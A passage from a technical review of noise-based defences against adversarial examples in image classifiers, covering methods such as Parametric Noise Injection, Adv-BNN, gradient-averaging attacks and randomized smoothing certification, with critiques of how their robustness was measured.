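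Averaging predictions over fifty noisy runs raised accuracy by about 8 points over a single run against weaker attacks, but did worse than a single run once the average distortion passed 0.93. Liu, Cheng and colleagues suggest that most noise draws give the wrong label by then, so the average is reliably wrong, while a single draw is sometimes right by luck.

The STL-10 experiments used a small convolutional network with the same noise levels. The results, plotted as curves, again show RSE doing best under strong attacks. Training on noisy images with capped activations, which came second on CIFAR-10, did worse on STL-10 than no defence, so rankings on CIFAR-10 may not carry over to other images.

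Dziedzic and Krishnan later attacked RSE, which they call RobustNet, using a version of PGD that averages gradients over ten noise draws at each step. Accuracy fell by about 10% compared with ordinary PGD, and further draws had diminishing effect. So part of the measured robustness came from randomized gradients, but a substantial part remained under this attack.

### Adversarial noise inside the network

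Adversarial noise on activations extends the idea behind FGSM to the hidden layers. You, Ye and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Noise Layer*, run each batch through the network twice. The first pass gives the gradient g of the loss with respect to the activations h of each layer. In the second pass, the program adds the noise

η = r × (standard deviation of h) × g / (largest absolute entry of g),

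and updates the weights with the resulting loss. The number r is random, lies between 0 and a chosen maximum ε, and averages ε/2. With ε = 0.05, the most affected activation typically moves by 2.5% of the layer's standard deviation. After training, the program removes the noise layers.

The second pass nearly doubled the time per epoch, from 14.3 to 27.6 seconds for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10. A faster version, which stores recent gradients for each class and uses them on the next batch, took 15.8 seconds per epoch. This works because images of the same class produce similar gradients. On MNIST, the average cosine similarity between the gradients of two images was 0.77 within one class and between −0.13 and 0.09 across classes.

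The direction of the noise affects accuracy on clean images. With VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, adversarial noise reduced the error on these images from 7.8% to 6.2%, whereas Gaussian noise raised it to 7.9%. Noise in the opposite direction, which lowers the loss, raised the error to 54.3% because the network learned to rely on information about the label that was missing at test time.

The evidence for robustness is much weaker, because You, Ye and colleagues tested only one attack, FGSM. At 8/255, their network scored 61.0%, compared with 53.9% for FGSM training and 33.8% for an ordinary network. A network can resist FGSM and still fail completely under PGD, so an FGSM score alone is almost no evidence of robustness. They present the method mainly as a remedy for overfitting, and their results support that use.

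Adversarial Noise Propagation (ANP) has had a tougher test. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Training Robust Deep Neural Networks via Adversarial Noise Propagation*, build up the noise over k passes through the same batch. Each pass updates the weights and then the noise r in each chosen layer:

new r = (1 − η) × old r + (ε/k) × g / ‖g‖.

Here η sets how fast old noise fades, ε is the total step size, and ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient g with respect to that layer's values. Backpropagation already computes g, so the noise adds almost no computation per pass. "Free" training reuses gradients in a similar way. The k passes still multiply the training computation unless the trainer reduces the number of epochs. The program adds the noise just before the activation function and feeds the network only clean images.

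Liu, Liu and colleagues got the most robust VGG-16 by adding noise to only its first four layers. Adding noise to deeper layers reduced robustness. They also derive an upper bound on how far the noise can move the output, in which noise from early layers passes through more weight matrices. This bound does not prove that early layers matter more, and they describe the reason for their result as unclear.

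They tested ANP with FGSM and several iterative attacks in the black-box setting, and with PGD, C&W and BPDA in the white-box setting. The white-box results for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255 for PGD and BPDA, were:

| Training | Clean | PGD | C&W | BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 83.1% | 41.4% | 42.4% | 41.9% |
| "Free", 4 repeats | 88.9% | 38.2% | 42.3% | 41.2% |
| ANP | 91.7% | 28.9% | 48.1% | 43.5% |

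Liu, Liu and colleagues conclude that ANP has a significant advantage in the white-box setting and mention only a slight weakness against PGD on ImageNet. Their CIFAR-10 figures contradict this. An attacker can choose the attack, so a method should be judged by its lowest score, and ANP's is 12.5 points below that of PGD training. ANP's higher score under BPDA does not make up for this, since that attack took only five steps. On MNIST at a budget of 0.2, ANP and PGD training tied at 59.1% under PGD. That is a low baseline, since Mądry and colleagues reached 93.2% at the larger budget of 0.3, though with a different network.

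ANP works better when combined with adversarial training than by itself. Adding it to PGD training raised accuracy under PGD from 41.4% to 44.3% but lowered clean accuracy by 1.1 points. Adding it to TRADES raised accuracy under PGD from 47.6% to 49.8%. By itself, ANP also helped with common corruptions such as blur and snow. On a scale where an unprotected network's corruption error is 100, ANP scored 75.7, PGD training 98.1, and training with Gaussian noise on the inputs 117.2.

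### Parametric Noise Injection

RSE requires someone to choose the noise level by hand. In *Parametric Noise Injection*, Rakin, He and Fan (2018) let the network learn it during adversarial training. For an entry v of a weight or activation tensor, their method (PNI) uses

noisy v = v + α × η, with η drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.

σ is the standard deviation of the tensor's entries, σ = √[(1/N) Σ (v − μ)²], where N is the number of entries and μ is their mean. The formula as printed in the paper omits the square, so it always gives zero. The scale α is usually one learned number per layer and starts at 0.25. If α = 0.1, the noise has a tenth of the standard deviation of that layer's weights.

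Backpropagation treats each noise draw as a constant, so the gradient for α is

Σ η × (gradient of the loss with respect to noisy v),

summed over all entries of the tensor. Rakin and colleagues exempt α from weight decay, which would otherwise pull it towards zero. They minimize the half-and-half mixture of clean and attacked loss, and the noise stays on at prediction time.

Without adversarial training, α shrinks to almost zero. In a ResNet-20 trained on clean CIFAR-10 images, it ended between 0.001 and 0.009 in every layer, and accuracy under PGD was 0%. This would be expected from the curvature penalty, because noise raises the average training loss and the optimizer can lower that loss by shrinking the noise.

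Adversarial training prevented the collapse only when the noise was also on during attack generation. α then settled at 0.146 in the first layer, 0.771 in the fifth, and 0.033 or less in every later layer. Accuracy was 84.9% on clean images and 45.9% under PGD. With the noise off during attack generation, α stayed near zero in every layer except one, where it rose to 5.856, and accuracy fell to 71.0% on clean images and 18.1% under PGD. Rakin and colleagues describe the choice of α as a trade-off, with less noise helping clean accuracy and more noise helping robustness.

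They then tested the same trained networks with the noise on and off. The results for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, under seven-step PGD at 8/255, were:

| Where the noise goes | Clean, noise on | PGD, noise on | Clean, noise off | PGD, noise off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (plain adversarial training) | – | – | 83.8% | 39.1% |
| Weights | 84.9% | 45.9% | 85.5% | 31.5% |
| Input image | 85.1% | 43.3% | 84.8% | 34.9% |
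| Layer outputs | 85.2% | 43.8% | 85.2% | 33.9% |
| Layer inputs | 84.7% | 43.6% | 84.0% | 33.5% |

The network beats plain adversarial training by 4.7 points with noise on its layer outputs, but is 5.2 points worse when that noise is turned off. If the noise had acted mainly as a regularizer, the trained weights should have stayed robust without it. A mismatch between training and testing is also unlikely to explain the drop, because clean accuracy hardly changes when the noise is turned off.

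Rakin and colleagues trained networks of seven sizes with noise added to the weights. With the noise switched off, six of the seven were less robust than the same network given plain adversarial training. The exception was ResNet-56, which scored 41.6% without the noise and 40.1% with plain adversarial training. In the widest network, the noise raised accuracy under PGD from 46.1% to 49.1%, but switching the noise off lowered accuracy to 43.8%.

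### Does the noise only mask the gradient?

To address the possible objection that the noise merely confuses the attack, Rakin and colleagues checked for five signs of gradient masking that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner described in 2018. Masking is likely if one-step attacks outperform iterative ones, if black-box attacks outperform white-box ones, if attacks with no limit on perturbation size fail to reach 100% success, if random search finds adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks miss, or if allowing larger perturbations does not help the attacker. Rakin and colleagues report none of these signs, although they ruled out the fourth by argument, without running a random search.

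Raising the number of PGD steps to 100 did not break the network, and accuracy levelled off at about 40 steps. When attack images made using a noisy network were tested on a plain adversarially trained one, and vice versa, accuracy was about 75% in both directions, which suggests that noise did not make the attack images weaker.

None of this rules out partial masking. A noisy gradient still contains some information, so PGD will still beat FGSM and transferred attacks, and will succeed completely at a large enough budget. Extra steps only partly compensate for the noise, because each step keeps only the sign of a single noisy gradient and the errors do not fully cancel. Rakin and colleagues do not report the test that was needed, an attack that averages the gradient over many noise draws before each step. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) later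 examined PNI, with noise on the weights and on layer outputs. As its title indicates, a defence that passes the checklist may still be masking gradients.

Black-box tests are also inconclusive. ZOO, an attack that estimates gradients from the network's outputs, succeeded on 57.7% of 200 images against weight noise, compared with nearly 80% against plain adversarial training, but random outputs disturb these estimates too. Dziedzic and Krishnan found that randomness also disrupts the Boundary attack, which starts from an already misclassified image and moves it towards the original. Against RSE, only about 20% of the starting images were still misclassified when the main part of the attack began.

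Two groups have retested PNI with averaged gradients. *Learn2Perturb* (2020) averaged them over 80 noise draws at every PGD step on CIFAR-10. PNI scored 48.7% and Adv-BNN, an adversarially trained network with random weights, scored 51.2%. Learn2Perturb's own method, which learns how strongly to perturb each layer's features, scored 53.3%. PNI's accuracy clearly did not collapse, but all three networks are noisy. Measuring what the noise adds would require testing a noise-free network of the same design under the same attack.

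Dziedzic and Krishnan made that comparison with ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Under C&W, PNI on the weights was as robust as plain adversarial training at most distortions and slightly more robust only at high ones. RSE alone was more robust than adversarial training under C&W but less robust under PGD. RSE combined with adversarial training beat PNI in most of their white-box tests. These results most likely mean that PNI's published lead of 6.8 points on ResNet-20 overstates its benefit, but that noise throughout the network can add some robustness to adversarial training.

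They also explain why noise on activations tends to work better than noise on weights. A convolutional network has roughly ten times as many activations as weights, and the activations vary about ten times as much, so they can absorb more noise. In a network trained without noise, weight noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 did not improve robustness, and 0.02 at prediction time reduced accuracy to chance. Learning the noise scale in RSE usually made the noise too small and the network much less robust, so the trainer still has to tune the level by hand.

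### Correlated noise, hardware faults and rescaling

Work in 2026 has tried new kinds and sources of noise, as well as methods that need no added noise. *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026) compares independent noise on activations with correlated noise, in which many units shift together. It uses the AutoPGD attack, the version of PGD in AutoAttack that adjusts its own step size. At an attack strength of 0.166, accuracy was 55% with correlated noise, 34% with independent noise scaled separately for each unit, 24% with independent noise scaled equally for all units, and 0% with no noise.

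Under Square, a black-box attack that uses random search instead of gradients, correlated noise had a much smaller advantage, and only at the highest strength. A defence that helps much more against gradient attacks than against random search may be masking gradients, but Square is also a weaker attack, so differences between networks would tend to be smaller. Correlated noise also helped with a wide range of ordinary image changes, a benefit that cannot come from confusing an attacker, whereas independent noise helped mainly with noisy images.

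Omidi, Tahmasivand and colleagues (2026), in *Faults That Fortify*, add noise by lowering the voltage of a graphics processor during training until it makes occasional arithmetic errors. They then run the finished network at normal voltage. They reduced the voltage from 1.031 to as little as 0.806 volts at the same clock speed and report power savings of 34–39%. They trained three small networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with and without adversarial training, and plotted their robustness to 100-step PGD over a range of attack budgets. In every case, the network trained at low voltage was more robust, though the gain was smaller for the deepest of the three, MobileNetV3.

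The finished network is deterministic, so random gradients at test time cannot explain the gain. The proposed explanation is that the errors act as a regularizer. But nearly all the errors changed a number's digits and not its exponent, mostly in the least significant places, and a trained network's accuracy was almost the same at either voltage. The noise penalty is proportional to the variance, so errors this small should add almost nothing to the loss. The rarer exponent errors, which can change a number by a factor of two or more, might matter more. Each comparison used the same random seed at both voltages. Repeating it with several seeds, and with AutoAttack as well as PGD, would show whether the effect is real.

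Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, rescale activations instead of adding noise to them. Their module, A3, sits near the end of the network. A small learned layer divides the channels into two groups, and the module computes

f = ln(1 + s₂) / ln(1 + s₁),

where s₁ is the total size of all activations and s₂ the total in the first group. At prediction time it multiplies the first group by 1 − f and the second by f. If s₁ is 1,000 and s₂ is 300, f is 0.83, so the first group shrinks to 17% of its size and the second to 83%. During training, the module also produces an amplified copy, with factors of 1 + f and 2 − f. Extra loss terms push the network to do worse with the amplified copy than with the shrunken one.

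The rescaling itself is deterministic, but the formula that assigns the channels includes random draws. Gonçalves and colleagues also tested a fixed threshold in place of the draws, and a network that had trained with A3 but ran without it. Their results for adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 were:

| Network | Clean | Under 20-step PGD | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
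| Plain adversarial training | 85.0% | 49.1% | 44.3% |
| With A3 | 84.4% | 58.7% | 47.3% |
| With A3, fixed threshold | 83.9% | 52.2% | 46.8% |
| Trained with A3, module off at test | 85.1% | 51.6% | 46.7% |

A3 raises accuracy by 9.5 points under PGD but only 3.0 under AutoAttack, a stronger test. Switching the module on at test time adds 7.1 points under PGD and 0.6 under AutoAttack, which suggests that it mainly makes PGD less effective. The rest of the gain under AutoAttack, about 2.4 points, comes from training with the module. With PNI on ResNet-20, by contrast, training with noise left the network less robust once the noise was off.

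The full 3.0 points is only about half of what the simpler method of weight averaging added to PGD training in Pan and Yao's benchmark.

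## Attacking a noisy network correctly

A network that draws fresh noise on every pass can look robust to PGD only because its gradients are noisy. At a pixel where the gradient noise is large compared with the average gradient, the direction of a PGD step is nearly random.

### Averaging over noise draws

Suppose the gradient at one pixel has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 1 across noise draws. A single draw has the correct sign about 58% of the time. Averaging n independent draws divides the standard deviation by √n, so the sign is correct about 84% of the time with 25 draws and 98% with 100.

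In *Adv-BNN*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2018) argue that averaging over several noise draws at each step is unnecessary because the noise cancels over the many steps of PGD. It cancels only partly, because the budget limits how far each pixel can move. For example, with steps of 2/255, a budget of 8/255 and a constant average gradient, a single draw per step makes the pixel wander back and forth, and the projection discards any movement beyond the budget. The pixel's average position levels off only 47% of the way to the worst-case edge. With 25 draws per step, it levels off at 94%. Steps a tenth of the size also help, bringing the pixel 93% of the way with single draws after several hundred steps, because its position then reflects many gradients.

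The usual repair is to average before each step:

new x = project [ x + α × sign( (1/n) × Σ gradient of L(x, noise draw i) ) ],

where the sum runs over n fresh noise draws and α is the step size. Athalye and colleagues introduced the idea in 2018 under the name expectation over transformation (EOT).

Many noisy classifiers average their probabilities over several runs before choosing a label. The attacker can compute the gradient of the loss on these averaged probabilities, as Däubener and Fischer (2022) do in *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks*. With cross-entropy, this gradient differs from the average of the gradients from each run, because that average gives extra weight to runs where the correct class has a low probability.

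No fixed number of draws suits every network. A practical method is to hold the number of steps constant and attack the same images with 1, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 draws, continuing until robust accuracy stops falling. The tester then raises the number of steps to check that accuracy does not fall further. Halving the error in the gradient takes four times as many draws, so the computation required rises quickly. An attack with 100 steps and 40 draws per step needs 4,000 forward-backward passes per image.

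### Adv-BNN and its retest

Adv-BNN shows how much the choice of attack can matter. It combines adversarial training with a Bayesian neural network, in which each weight has a probability distribution instead of a single value. For each weight, the network learns a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and every pass draws

w = μ + σ × η, with η from a standard normal distribution.

In each training step, the program attacks the images with PGD, drawing new weights at every attack step. It then draws weights once more, computes the loss on the attacked images, and updates all the means and standard deviations. The loss is cross-entropy plus a penalty for moving away from a prior, a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation s₀. For one weight, the penalty is proportional to

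ln(s₀/σ) + (σ² + μ²)/(2s₀²) − ½.

The first term grows without limit as σ approaches zero, which prevents the network from learning to switch off its noise, as happened with Parametric Noise Injection on clean images. The method doubles the number of stored parameters. At prediction time, 10 to 20 runs are enough for a stable average.

Liu, Li and colleagues tested Adv-BNN on CIFAR-10, STL-10 and ImageNet-143, a subset of ImageNet with 143 classes, 18,073 training images and 64 by 64 pixels per image. They used PGD with one weight draw per step and L-infinity budgets on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, where 0.035 is about 9/255:

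| Images | Budget | Adversarial training | Adv-BNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0 (clean) | 80.3% | 79.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.035 | 31.1% | 45.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.07 | 10.3% | 18.6% |
| STL-10 | 0 (clean) | 63.2% | 59.9% |
| STL-10 | 0.035 | 27.4% | 37.6% |
| STL-10 | 0.07 | 7.0% | 21.1% |
| ImageNet-143 | 0 (clean) | 48.7% | 47.3% |
| ImageNet-143 | 0.01 | 23.0% | 39.3% |
| ImageNet-143 | 0.02 | 7.5% | 24.6% |

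A Bayesian network without adversarial training was no more robust than an ordinary one. The researchers also raised the number of PGD steps to 1,000, saw little change in accuracy, and concluded that a stronger attacker would gain almost nothing. As the single-pixel example shows, accuracy can level off while the attack is still far from the worst case.

Zimmermann (2019), in *Comment on Adv-BNN*, attacked the released STL-10 network again, using 150 steps and averaging the gradient over several weight draws at each one. Zimmermann also tuned the adversarial training of the ordinary network, which has no noise and so needs no averaging, and trained a version of Adv-BNN on images from the averaged attack:

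| Network | Clean | 0.035, one draw | 0.035, averaged | 0.07, one draw | 0.07, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, better tuned | 53.9% | 30.6% | – | 10.8% | – |
| Adv-BNN | 59.9% | 37.6% | 30.3% | 21.1% | 8.6% |
| Adv-BNN, trained on the averaged attack | 53.2% | 38.2% | 31.2% | 31.2% | 13.4% |

At a perturbation size of 0.035, Adv-BNN originally led the baseline by 10.2 points of robust accuracy. Averaging the gradient in the attack removes 7.3 of those points and tuning the baseline removes another 3.2, which leaves Adv-BNN 0.3 points behind. At 0.07, the same changes turn a 14.1-point lead into a 2.2-point deficit. Adv-BNN's clean accuracy is still six points higher than the tuned baseline's, so it remains a reasonable compromise between clean and robust accuracy, but these results no longer provide evidence that random weights add robustness.

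Training on the averaged attack brought small gains over the tuned baseline, of 0.6 points at 0.035 and 2.6 points at 0.07. With 8,000 test images, the smaller gain is within sampling error. The larger gain exceeds sampling error, but Zimmermann accepts that it may come from the choice of training settings.

The retest covers only STL-10, because problems in the published code kept Zimmermann from repeating the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-143 experiments. Adv-BNN kept real robustness on CIFAR-10 when Learn2Perturb later tested it with averaged gradients, but how much of that robustness comes from the noise is unknown.

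### When averaging misses

Averaging gradients suits noise that shifts the network slightly in many directions, but it can fail when the classifier picks at random from a few quite different networks. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, proposed such a classifier and reported 55% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under an adapted PGD attack, compared with 42% for adversarial training. With so few networks, the attack could compute the average gradient exactly.

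Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, showed that the attack was still flawed. They proved that, for linear classifiers, the averaged attack is the same as ordinary PGD on an auxiliary classifier that may not be in the ensemble. Suppose an image has two features, both 0, and belongs to the positive class. One classifier computes 1 + x₁ and the other 1 + x₂, a coin toss picks between them, and the attacker has an L2 budget of 1.2. Lowering x₁ by 1.2 fools the first classifier, so the true accuracy under attack is 50%. The averaged gradient instead lowers both features by 0.85, which fools neither classifier, so an attacker relying on it would measure an accuracy of 100%.

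More draws or steps would not help here, because the attack has already maximized the average cross-entropy, which is the wrong quantity to maximize. That average is 0.62 when both features fall by 0.85 and 0.56 when one falls by 1.2, although only the second change causes errors.

Dbouk and Shanbhag propose an attack, ARC, that goes through the networks one at a time. It adjusts the current perturbation to fool the next network and keeps the change only if the ensemble's average accuracy does not rise. The reported gain of about 15 points disappeared against ARC. On all five architectures in their main CIFAR-10 comparison, the random pair did worse than a single adversarially trained network. A test of a classifier like this should therefore attack each member separately as well as the average, and measure errors as well as loss.

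### Fixed noise and repeated attempts

If noise protects a classifier by being unpredictable, reusing the same noise for every image should remove the protection. In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) tested this with three defences on CIFAR-10 by resetting the random seed before each prediction.

Randomized smoothing takes a majority vote over noisy copies of the image. With about five or more copies, the versions with fixed and random noise were equally robust to PGD. The second defence adds noise to the image and then refines it with an energy-based model, a network that also scores how natural an image looks. Keeping its noise fixed made almost no difference.

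DiffPure, which adds noise and removes it with a diffusion model, lost more accuracy when its noise was fixed. Its robust accuracy was 88% with fresh noise and 67% with one fixed noise pattern. Alternating between two patterns gave 83%, and three patterns matched fresh noise. Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of the robustness comes from the denoising. The 21-point drop could mean that fresh noise makes DiffPure more robust, or that it only makes PGD less effective and the 88% was too high. An attack that averages gradients over many noise draws would help to show which explanation is right.

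Fresh noise also creates a weakness of its own. An attacker who can submit the same image many times may need only one wrong answer. If the classifier is right with probability p on each attempt, independently, it is right on all N attempts with probability p^N. For p = 0.99 and N = 100,

0.99^100 = 0.37,

so the attacker succeeds at least once 63% of the time without changing the image. A deterministic classifier gives the same answer on every attempt, so retrying gains nothing.

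How much repeated attempts lower accuracy depends on how the errors are spread across images. If a classifier is always right on 99% of images and always wrong on the rest, its accuracy stays at 99% after any number of attempts. Voting over many noisy copies brings a classifier closer to this case. Suppose a single noisy run is right 70% of the time and otherwise always gives the same wrong label. A vote over 101 runs is then almost never wrong, even in 100 attempts. If a single run is right only 60% of the time, the vote is right about 98% of the time, and the chance that it is right in all 100 attempts is only about 13%. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Lucas and colleagues, the accuracy of smoothing with fresh noise fell below that of the fixed version as attempts increased, even with votes over 100 copies.

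Retrying matters for a spam filter or a login check, where each attempt takes little effort and one success is enough. It matters less where an attacker gets a single chance or the system blocks repeated submissions.

Fixing the noise also makes testing easier, because a tester can search a grid of perturbations in a few dimensions on a deterministic classifier and compare the results with PGD in the same space. Lucas and colleagues did this for k-Winners-Take-All, a deterministic defence that keeps only the largest activations in each layer. PGD with 20 restarts found 91% of the images known to be vulnerable, and the grid search found 95%. On an undefended network, PGD found all the vulnerable images.

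If the noise is fixed, an attacker who knows it can optimize against it, so the statistical guarantee that smoothing provides no longer holds. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) partly remedies this by proving that a classifier with enough fixed noise draws has, with high probability, nearly the same adversarial loss as the random original. The number of draws needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of options the attacker has.

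Averaging can also help without randomness. In *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles*, Lao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) shift the image by a few pixels in every direction, realign the network's features and average them. They added this to an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and attacked it with 100-step PGD that used the gradients from every shift. Accuracy was 52.4%, compared with 46.4% without averaging. They do not report AutoAttack results for an attacker who knows the shifts.

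### Does unpredictability itself protect?

Däubener and Fischer make the best case that some protection remains however many draws the attacker averages. The attacker computes the perturbation with one set of noise draws, and the classifier then predicts with another, so the attack direction rarely matches the quickest route to an error. For a linear classifier, the prediction survives if

(distance to the decision boundary) / cos(angle between the two directions) > length of the perturbation.

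If the decision boundary is 0.8 away and the perturbation has length 1, an attack in exactly the right direction succeeds. If the cosine of the angle between the attack direction and the right direction is 0.7, the boundary is 0.8/0.7 = 1.14 away along the attack direction, and the attack fails. More noise draws make the attack direction more accurate, but the attacker cannot predict the noise that the classifier will draw next, so some angle between the two directions always remains.

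Their experiments on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing, are consistent with this. Accuracy fell as the attacker used more draws, but the cosine stayed below 1. Däubener and Fischer suggest that the same effect explains why the accuracy of Parametric Noise Injection levelled off above that of a noise-free network as PGD took more steps.

They also found that the number of draws the classifier uses for prediction hardly affects its robustness. For a CIFAR-10 network with random dropout, accuracy under attack was 47.2% with one draw and 47.0% with 100. With more draws, the angle shrinks, but so does the gradient, and the two effects cancel. As the number of draws grows, the classifier approaches a deterministic average of all its noisy versions, apparently without losing robustness. So the remaining angle makes an attack weaker only compared with one that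 could foresee the noise, and is not evidence that a noisy classifier is more robust than its own average.

Turning the noise off leaves a single network with its central weights, which can behave quite differently from the average over the noise. This may partly explain why networks trained with Parametric Noise Injection lost robustness when tested without noise.

Theory gives a more exact answer. Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, prove that

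error of the random mixture under attack = average error of its members under attack − average "matching penny gap".

For each image, the gap is the share of members that an attacker can fool using a separate perturbation for each, minus the largest share that a single perturbation can fool. In the two-feature example, the attacker can fool either classifier but not both with the same perturbation, so the gap is 1 − ½ = ½. Under attack, choosing between the classifiers by coin toss gives the right answer half the time, while either one alone is always wrong. Randomness therefore helps when the members have different weaknesses. If the same perturbation fools them all, the gap is zero and the mixture is no better than its best member.

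With two classes, however, some deterministic classifier always does at least as well as the random one. It labels an image "positive" whenever the random classifier's probability of doing so is above some threshold. In the example, a threshold below one half means labeling an image "positive" if either classifier does. The attacker then has to fool both, which takes an L2 change of 1.41 and exceeds the budget. This rule makes images of the negative class easier to attack, but the theorem guarantees that at least one threshold matches the random classifier over the whole dataset.

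The guarantee fails with more than two classes. *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) constructs datasets with many classes where the best random classifier has a much lower error under attack than the best deterministic one. It also identifies three conditions the data must meet for this to happen, which common image datasets may not meet. If the classes are as well separated as *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* requires, randomness cannot improve on the best deterministic classifier, though a random mixture could still beat the networks people can train.

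These theorems concern average accuracy, where each attack gets one attempt. Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues point out that an attacker who can retry succeeds more often against a random classifier than this average implies.

### Random answers to query attacks

Noise is more clearly useful against attackers who see only the scores a network returns and cannot compute gradients. Such an attacker changes the image slightly, checks whether the score of the correct class fell, and keeps the change if it did. Noise makes the scores vary randomly, so this comparison becomes unreliable.

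*Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) multiplies all of the network's raw scores (logits) by one random factor, drawn anew for each query. The highest score stays highest, so the label and the clean accuracy do not change, but the probabilities vary widely. With two classes whose logits differ by 1, the gap between their probabilities is 0.24 for a factor of 0.5 and almost 1 for a factor of 10.

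On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with a budget of 12.75/255, the Square attack fooled the undefended network on every image it had classified correctly. With factors between 0.5 and 10 it succeeded on 59.9%, and with factors up to 1,000 on 43.1%. Dashtbani and colleagues then let the attacker average several queries at each step:

| Defence | 1 query per step | 5 queries | 10 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise on the input | 56.8% | 77.4% | 82.7% |
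| Random scaling, 0.5 to 10 | 40.5% | 50.5% | 55.5% |
| Random scaling, 0.5 to 1,000 | 36.3% | 41.2% | 42.5% |

The figures are attack success rates, so lower is better for the defender. Averaging helps the attacker against all three, and Dashtbani and colleagues concede that enough repeated queries could remove the randomness.

Against random scaling, lowering a ratio of differences between logits may work better than averaging. Random scaling multiplies every logit by the same factor, so these ratios do not change. For logits of 5, 3 and 1, the ratio (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) is 0.5 whatever the factor. An attacker could therefore lower such a ratio with a single query per step, as long as the returned scores have enough digits. Very large factors may make this attack harder, because most probabilities then round to exactly 0 or 1.

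Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, avoid randomness because attackers can average it away. Their defence alters the returned probabilities deterministically, keeping the original label, so that the gradient an attacker infers points away from the true one. With a limit of 1,000 queries, the Square attack succeeded on 30.7% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 47.3% for random scaling. Its advantage was smaller when they adapted the attacks to the defences. On an ImageNet vision transformer, the stronger of two adapted attacks succeeded on 30.1% of images against their defence and 36.2% against random scaling. The defence also makes the probabilities less accurate. On ImageNet, it changed them by an average total of 0.58 per image, compared with 0.33 for random scaling.

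Neither defence changes which images the network misclassifies. An attacker can avoid both by building adversarial examples on a similar network and transferring them, or by using only the returned labels, although label-only attacks usually need far more queries. The defences make one kind of attack harder and can be added to an adversarially trained network, but they do not change that network's accuracy under a white-box attack on its labels.

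## Randomized smoothing, where noise gives a guarantee

Randomized smoothing classifies an image by a majority vote over noisy copies of it, and guarantees that no attack within a certain distance of the original image can change the winning label. For the noisy networks described so far, robustness can only be estimated by testing, and a better attack may lower the estimate.

### The smoothed classifier and its theorem

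Take any classifier f, called the base classifier. The smoothed classifier g gives an image x the label that f gives most often to noisy copies of x:

g(x) = the class c with the highest probability that f(x + noise) = c.

The noise in each pixel value is independent, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Earlier work had proved that g resists small L2 changes. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found the largest radius that the vote can guarantee. Suppose the top class has a probability of at least p_A and every other class has at most p_B. Then no change shorter than

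R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

can change the label. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28. The other classes share at most 1 − p_A between them, so p_B = 1 − p_A is always a safe choice, and the radius becomes σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A).

To see why this holds, picture the noisy copies as a cloud around x. An attacker who adds δ to the image moves the whole cloud by δ. All we know about f is that it gives the top label to at least a share p_A of the original cloud. In the worst case for the defender, f gives the top label to everything on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to δ, since those are the points that the moving cloud leaves behind fastest. The boundary then lies σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A) from x. After the move, the top label's probability is

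Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − length of δ / σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. This stays above one half until the cloud's centre reaches the boundary. With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, the boundary is 0.64 away, and a change of length 0.4 lowers the probability from 90% to about 68%, so the label survives.

A linear classifier is this worst case, so no proof that uses only the vote probabilities can give a larger radius. The theorem assumes nothing about f, which can have any size or architecture and can itself be random.

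### Sampling, certifying and abstaining

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it:

1. Run 100 noisy copies of the image through the network and note the most common label.
2. Run 100,000 new copies and count how many get that label.
3. Calculate a lower bound on p_A from the count, using a method that gives too high a bound at most 0.1% of the time.
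4. If the bound is above one half, return the label and the radius σ × Φ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise, abstain.

Suppose σ is 0.5 and 90,300 of the 100,000 copies get the label "cat". The lower bound is 0.900, and the certified L2 radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. If 903 of only 1,000 copies got that label, the bound would be about 0.87 and the radius 0.57.

The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the bound on p_A is slightly below 1, so the radius cannot exceed 3.81σ, or 0.95 for σ = 0.25. With the 10,000 copies used in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026), the limit falls to 0.80. Certifying larger radii requires more noise, which makes the images harder to classify.

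Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test images that the procedure labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r. Unlike accuracy under an attack, it is a lower bound on robustness, apart from a small chance of sampling error.

### What the radius means in the L-infinity norm

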